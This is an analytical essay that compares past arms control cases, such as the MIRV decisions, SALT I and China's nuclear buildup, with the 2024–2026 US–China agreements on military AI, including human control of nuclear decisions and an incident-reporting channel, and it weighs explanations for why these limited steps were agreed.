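The American advantage in warheads came from multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and had them ready to deploy by 1970, before the Soviet Union had started its own tests. A ban on MIRVs at that point would have stopped the arms race from shifting from missiles to warheads.

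Others could have checked such a ban from outside, because a state has to test a new missile in flight before it can rely on it, and its rivals can watch. Arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that a government advisory committee told the Nixon administration it could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors. The administration instead offered Moscow a ban that required on-site inspections. According to Krepon's earlier post, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the offer also required the Soviet Union to dismantle early-warning radars and accept limits on its air defenses. Dobrynin thought Washington knew that Moscow would refuse. Kissinger later wrote that the proposal gave the United States "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations."

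The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, and by Kieninger's account it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. That December, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told a Senate committee that both countries would have been better off without the weapons.

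Krepon thinks Kissinger probably did think through the consequences of MIRVs. In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo explaining that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency and led the SALT delegation, had warned in 1969 that if an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

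Kieninger presents it more as a mistake about timing, in which Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how quickly the Soviets would catch up. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its largest missile by 1978. The two accounts are compatible, since officials could know that a rival would follow without knowing when.

The mistake about timing may also have been smaller than it looks. In 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the five-year agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. If the Soviet Union had 3,700 warheads in 1974 and added 500 a year, it would have had about 5,200 when the agreement expired in 1977, still fewer than the American 5,900, and Kissinger would have been right about the number of warheads.

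The more serious mistake was probably expecting the United States to be better off with MIRVs even after the Soviet Union had them. Kissinger and Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, both seem to have expected this. Kissinger thought the United States needed MIRVs to offset the missiles the Soviet Union was adding every year. Laird valued them as a cheap way to improve American forces when Congress didn't want to spend more.

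But Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more and heavier warheads. By the mid-1970s, Pentagon officials feared that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most of America's land-based force in a surprise attack. However, the U.S. Department of Defense history records that the US Air Force thought the danger was greatly exaggerated, and White House analysts pointed out that American submarines could still retaliate. MIRVs clearly made the arms race larger, but it is less clear how much they reduced American security.

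It is also uncertain whether a ban on MIRVs was ever achievable. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban them the most important decision in the history of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and tight limits on missile defenses, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. A ban on tests in 1970 would have left the United States with a tested weapon and the Soviet Union without one, which is an unattractive offer to the country that is behind. The two governments did tentatively agree on a ceiling in November 1974, after the Soviet Union had caught up, but they set it at 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

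### China's refusal of nuclear limits

China is the follower in nuclear weapons, and the leader is asking for limits, whereas in AI the follower usually does. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The United States and Russia together have about 83% of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, or roughly 8,100. Even if China has more than 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of what either of them has now.

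Beijing has long argued that it is too far behind to take part in arms talks, The Irish Times reported in *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). According to Lo, in *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal*, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department said that before China joined, the United States would have to commit to reducing its arsenal to a level similar to China's. A follower that expects its arsenal to keep growing has reason to refuse a freeze at present levels.

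In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that limits on nuclear tests taught Chinese leaders to see arms control as a way for stronger states to stop weaker ones from catching up. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty limiting tests before China had tested a bomb. When China signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Both states had accepted the same rule, but that made little difference to China, which found it hard to improve its warheads under the ban.

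China therefore put building its forces and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring its rivals. Wu thinks this could change as the arsenal grows. If Chinese strategists become confident that enough of their weapons would survive an American first strike for China to retaliate, they will have less need for secrecy and more reason to worry about an accidental war. Rust (2025) takes up this argument in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* and suggests that the opportunity for talks may be growing.

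The steps that might become possible, however, are fairly modest. Wu has in mind launch notifications and similar confidence-building measures, and says experts widely regard limits on capability as unrealistic while China is so far behind. Wu also wants the United States, as the leading power, to restrain its own offensive and defensive weapons and accept that China can retaliate. Otherwise, American progress in missile defense and in finding Chinese missiles could weaken China's confidence as fast as new warheads build it.

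Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, gives a different account of why China is building. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the main motives are political and offers four pieces of evidence:

- American forces have improved gradually, while China's buildup has been sudden. China did not expand its arsenal much when the United States announced a large missile defense program in 1983 or when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.
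- Hundreds of new silos are an expensive way to get past missile defenses. Russia had the same worry and put its effort into new kinds of delivery systems.
- Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the buildup, and in private some still don't understand its military purpose.
- When foreign researchers found the silos, Beijing said nothing at first and later denied that it was expanding significantly. If American weapons were the reason, it could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

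According to Zhao, China's leader, Xi Jinping, believes that a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's political system and live peacefully with it. If so, Beijing wants a change in American attitudes, and having a particular number of warheads that could survive an attack will not persuade it to negotiate. Chinese officials have increasingly told Washington that the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons.

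The evidence for Zhao's view is good but not decisive. A secretive government might deny a buildup whatever its motive, and Zhao acknowledges that having many silos may help protect a force from a disarming strike. Recent production also fits Wu's explanation fairly well. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports a Pentagon estimate that China had put missiles in about 100 of its new silos while making warheads more slowly than before. A state that mainly wanted to impress its rival with numbers would have reason to make them faster, although production problems might also explain the slowdown.

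In November 2026 Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. That might be an early sign of the change Wu predicts, but the evidence is weak. Their declaration contains no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it sets no timetable. Daryl Kimball points out in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, Britain and France have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

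China may also value the talks as leverage. It broke off an earlier round in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions. Trump had still not approved a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan when the three leaders met.

The next large arms sale to Taiwan could help us choose between the two explanations. If China continues talks on nuclear risks afterward, that would support Wu's view that a stronger China sees such talks as useful in themselves. If it breaks off the talks again, that would support Zhao's view that politics comes first.

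### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Size of the lead | What the rival could build | How to check compliance | Who proposed limits | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Britain ahead, but not for long | Sixteen new capital ships | Spies and the press | Follower | Parity in capital ships until the mid-1930s |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | A bomb by 1949 | International inspectors | Leader | No agreement |
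| MIRV, 1969–1972 | About four years | MIRVs by 1974 | Watching flight tests | Leader, on terms the follower would refuse | No ban, many more warheads |
| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity | 200 to 300 missiles a year | Satellites | Both, each for different weapons | Five-year cap on launchers |
| China, to 2026 | Several times China's arsenal | Over 1,000 warheads by 2030 | Satellites for silos, but not for warheads | Leader | Promise of talks, no limits |

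In the two cases that produced real limits, the rival was at or near parity and others could count the weapons from outside. Being able to verify a limit was not enough alone, since governments could have monitored MIRV tests, but the United States preferred to keep its lead. Rough parity was not enough either, since the great powers failed to limit aircraft between the world wars.

This suggests that a leader will agree to limits only if a rival is close behind and there is a practical way to check compliance, but five cases can't prove it. These cases are well known partly because governments negotiated and left records, so episodes in which a rival caught up and nobody proposed a limit are unlikely to be studied. The United States took part in all five and the Soviet Union in three, so the pattern may reflect how those two governments behaved rather than how leaders and followers behave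 in general.

Which side was leading is also partly a matter of judgment. In 1972, for example, the Soviet Union had more missiles while the United States had more warheads. Any simple rule about catching up also has exceptions. In the INF talks, a less revealing method of inspection and a change of Soviet leader seem to have mattered more than any change in which side was ahead.

### Why AI is harder to see and faster to copy

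Battleships took years to build in open yards. The closest equivalent in AI is a very large data center, which also takes time to build and can be found by satellite, but the models running inside are much harder to observe. Testing a MIRV meant launching a missile across thousands of kilometers, while a developer can test a new model or new targeting software without anyone outside the building noticing. A test ban, which could have stopped MIRVs, would therefore be much harder to verify for AI.

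Copying is also much faster now. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about four years after the United States had them ready, whereas the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in December 2026. That gap is about one-sixteenth as long, though a commercial model is not a finished weapon and an army may take much longer to put one to use. Stealing the plans for a MIRV would still have left the Soviet Union with years of engineering and testing, but someone who stole a model's weights would have a working copy and need only the chips to run it.

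Diplomacy has not sped up to keep pace with AI development. The SALT I talks lasted about two and a half years, roughly ten times the current lag between American and Chinese models. If the two countries' negotiators took that long to agree on a limit for models, both countries would probably exceed it before signing. They would do better to negotiate over something that changes slowly, such as the number of chips in large data centers.

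An agreement that capped AI chips but not research into better training methods could repeat the problem with SALT I, which capped missile launchers but left each side free to put more warheads on them. Both countries would have a reason to put more effort into training methods. The follower could then gain on the leader without adding chips, and satellites would not detect the change.

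## What the United States and China have agreed on military AI, and why

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to have officials discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They have not agreed to limit chips, models, drones or anything else either country builds. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but China's published account of their meeting contains no such agreement.

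### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," in the White House's words, quoted by Lonergan. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, so Washington gave up nothing new. China had not made it before, so Washington learned at least something about Chinese policy from Beijing's statement.

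The Lima statement is a narrow rule of use. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that warn of an attack or advise the person who decides. Under the statement, a president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would still be in control.

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China set out its position on military AI, calling for weapons to stay under human control and for major powers not to use the technology to seek overwhelming superiority. It announced no new limit on its own forces. Its position was much the same in a 2021 paper, where, as Lonergan notes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. A rule against seeking superiority suits the catching-up power, because it most constrains the state closest to achieving superiority.

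Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability." That phrase does not commit either military to anything specific. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credits the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Specialists in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were more guarded and discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for talks.

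The first concrete steps came in September. By Lonergan's account, American officials proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has AI in seventh place, after drug enforcement and before the lease of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The two sides agreed to:

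- establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026
- set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

Separately from the eight items, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese text does not link this memorandum to the AI channel. It is unclear which of the two would apply if a Chinese military drone malfunctioned and hit an American ship.

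The American text, as Lonergan quotes it, makes the same two promises but uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference could matter if someone has to decide what to report, because a simple targeting program that picked the wrong building would be an AI incident but hardly a superintelligence one.

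Public statements leave it unclear whether the November exchange took place. When a reporter asked for the date on October 8, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported on November 11 that Bessent had said in a speech to an American audience that work on a new round had begun. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. A week later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as planned for that month.

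### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent described their understanding on television in three ways, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- It should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
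- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would cover every shot by an autonomous drone, while the third would allow a drone to choose its own targets if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control," since a person who approves a machine's plan without reading it is involved without being in control.

China's state news agency published a different account on the day of the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own proposal and does not mention military decisions. It does report another agreement from the meeting, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Xinhua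 was not omitting all agreements.

Xi's words had also barely changed since September, when the Chinese summary of the Washington summit already stated that AI "must be kept under human control." Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. According to Reuters, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. Perhaps both leaders endorsed human control in general and Bessent described this as a military commitment. Or China may have accepted the commitment in private and preferred not to publish it. Either way, the evidence for an agreement is weaker than in 2024, when both governments put the same promise in writing. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

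| Step | What the governments published | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Rule of use for a single decision |
| White paper, November 2025 | China alone: human control, no pursuit of overwhelming superiority | Proposal |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Both: a relationship of "strategic stability" | General talks, short of notification |
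| Washington, September 2026 | Both: a dialogue and an incident channel | Notification |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States: humans take part in major military decisions. China: AI stays under human control | Rule of use in the American account, general principle in the Chinese one |

None of these steps is a ceiling or a freeze.

### Why Lonergan calls it confidence-building

Lonergan's judgment that the September measures are confidence-building and not arms control depends on what a state gives up by complying. Under the texts, either country could double its computing power and put AI in every drone it owns without breaking a promise. It could probably even stay silent about an accident, because neither text requires it to report one or sets a penalty for failing to.

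Bessent described the purpose as moving toward "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers." Lonergan thinks both governments see large military advantages in AI but worry about its risks, especially in decisions about nuclear weapons. China also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

Such a hotline could still prevent a war if it helped each side tell the other's accidents from its attacks. But a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. The other side will therefore believe that claim only if it can check it, for example against the system's records, and handing those over would reveal how the system works. A hotline thus involves the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspections, though in a much milder form.

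Lonergan was writing before the Shenzhen meeting, and the same test leads to a different conclusion there. If Bessent is right, each army has given up the option of letting a machine start a major operation by itself. That is a limit on use, so it would count as arms control even though it is unwritten and nobody can verify it. But it would constrain the two armies very little if neither wanted that option in the first place.

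### What each government says it wants

The American government wants information and early warning without any restriction on its own developers. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from new risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. But he also argued that American laboratories have to keep their lead, as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates that the two presidents took opposite positions on wider rules on the day they met. The American position allows talks but no limits on AI, which an opponent of limits could accept while the United States is well ahead.

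China says it wants wider participation and fewer barriers. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson calls for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue as one channel among others. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that in November, when a reporter asked about a supply-chain agreement on AI between the United States and nine other countries, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it. Both requests would help China, which depends on foreign chips and has more support in the UN than among chipmaking countries.

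Some Chinese commentary goes further than either government's text. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese state-media account that spoke to people close to the negotiations, lists three subjects for the November talks. It says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. Finally, they should bring more countries into the discussion. The second item would turn a voluntary hotline into a reporting obligation, with consequences for not complying. This is a commentator's proposal, and Beijing has not publicly adopted it.

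In the Caixin column, Abiri suggests that the next subject should instead be what developers are required to do before they release a system. An agreement on that would come closer to a real limit, since it would affect when a company could sell a model as well as what its government said afterward.

In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, describes the working groups and military contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized." The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, expects future meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts, according to *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), its assessment of the May summit. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Wang is describing how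 the two governments talk, while Heritage is describing what they disagree about.

### At the UN and the summits on military AI

Neither country has been more willing to accept limits in larger forums. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. The United States has long argued that existing laws of war are enough. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A weapon with all five features would be of little use to any commander. When a General Assembly committee voted by a large majority in November 2025 to move the Geneva talks forward, the United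 States voted against and China abstained.

Countries have also endorsed non-binding documents at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. The blueprint called for human control over actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, China accepted the narrower wording, which covers only the decision itself. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

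### Four explanations

At least four things could explain why the two governments agreed to these steps, and each predicts different timing and terms for agreements.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| China is closing the gap | As the American lead shrinks, and at American request | Limits on capabilities in which the United States expects to lose its lead |
| Both fear accidents | After an accident or a near miss, even when relations are bad | Warnings, human control, crisis communication |
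| Non-binding words cost little | When leaders need something to announce | Vague promises of what both would do anyway |
| AI is part of a trade bargain | Alongside trade deals and deadlines | Promises on AI in return for tariffs, chips or minerals |

Fear of accidents best explains what the two governments chose to discuss. The best explanation for why they promised so little is that making statements requires little of either side. The trade calendar explains some of the dates. China's progress is the explanation with the least evidence so far.

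Some evidence supports the narrowing gap as an explanation. American officials proposed the incident channel even though the United States is the leader, and AISI's estimates show China's lag in cyber capability shrinking during 2026. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on July 17 (Asia Times, 2026).

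Those partnerships are poor evidence of a narrowing gap, because they show diplomatic reach, not the quality of Chinese models. Reuters reported the planned dialogue only four days after the conference, which left little time for the conference to have caused it. American officials also don't talk as if they were losing. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own set of AI chips and software. Above all, a leader that expected to lose its advantage should try to trade that advantage for a limit, and the United States hasn't asked for one. China's progress might explain why Washington wanted to talk, but not what the two countries agreed.

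The explanation would look much stronger if Washington offered to restrict something of its own after a Chinese model matched the best American ones. If Washington made the same offer while its lead was growing, some other motive would have to explain it.

The promises the two governments made are roughly what we would expect if they were acting out of fear of accidents. Human control of nuclear weapons, incident reports and a military memorandum on crises all address machine failures or misunderstandings between rivals. The leading power can't remove these dangers by improving only its own systems.

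The timing fits this explanation less well. The promises came at scheduled meetings between the leaders, and the Chinese accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings mention no accident that prompted the promises. Nearly two months after the two sides agreed to set up the channel, public statements didn't identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Governments that expected a dangerous failure at any moment would presumably have settled those details first.

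If the government responsible for the first serious incident reports it to the other side within hours, despite the embarrassment, the fear is probably real. If the other side learns about it from the news instead, the channel was mostly symbolic.

The Shenzhen understanding seems to have been particularly easy to agree to, since it has no text, no definitions and no means of enforcement. Analysts told Reuters that Trump had come to Shenzhen to improve his standing after the Republicans lost control of Congress. American officials had already said that the trip would produce no announcements on tariff cuts, and Bessent afterward presented the understanding on AI as one of the trip's major achievements.

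But the two countries did not both sign the declaration in A Coruña, although it was also non-binding. Apparently even an unenforceable promise has drawbacks for a government when it is detailed or when dozens of other governments might later quote it. The idea that the two countries agreed because the promise demanded little of them therefore works best for short statements between two leaders. It also doesn't explain why they chose AI, when a promise about something else could have demanded just as little.

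To tell whether the United States and China agreed out of fear or because the promises demanded little of them, we can watch whether the promises become more precise. A list of incidents that each side must report by a deadline would demand more, because American and Chinese companies would have to admit failures to a rival government. If the two sides sign such a list, they must expect to get something for it. If the dialogue produces only further exchanges of views, the better explanation is still that the promises demanded little.

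The AI talks are also connected to trade. The two countries held their first AI dialogue of the Trump administration during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He, who lead the trade talks, also handled AI. In September the leaders approved the AI channel together with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and a two-month extension of their trade truce. ABC News reports that the White House also announced Chinese purchases of American coal and further work on supplies of rare earths, the metals on which China had imposed export controls.

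Items on the same list weren't necessarily exchanged for one another. Neither government has said it agreed to the AI channel in return for a tariff cut, and the same officials may have found it convenient to discuss both. The Lima statement came without any comparable trade package. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. On that view, progress on trade could make AI agreements easier to reach without being a concession made in return for them.

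The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi is hard to interpret. According to AsiaOne, three days before they met, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterward that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy. If China had been trading promises on AI for access to chips, it should have refused to make any. Bessent's account suggests that it made one anyway, which counts against the trade explanation, but Xinhua's account is consistent with China having made no promise.

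Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, which could offer a better test. If the truce lapses and officials keep meeting about AI, trade is not what holds the arrangement together. If a serious AI incident then happened during a renewed trade war, a prompt warning from the government responsible would be strong evidence that both sides fear accidents. Silence would be harder to interpret, because either insincere promises or a broken trade bargain could explain it.
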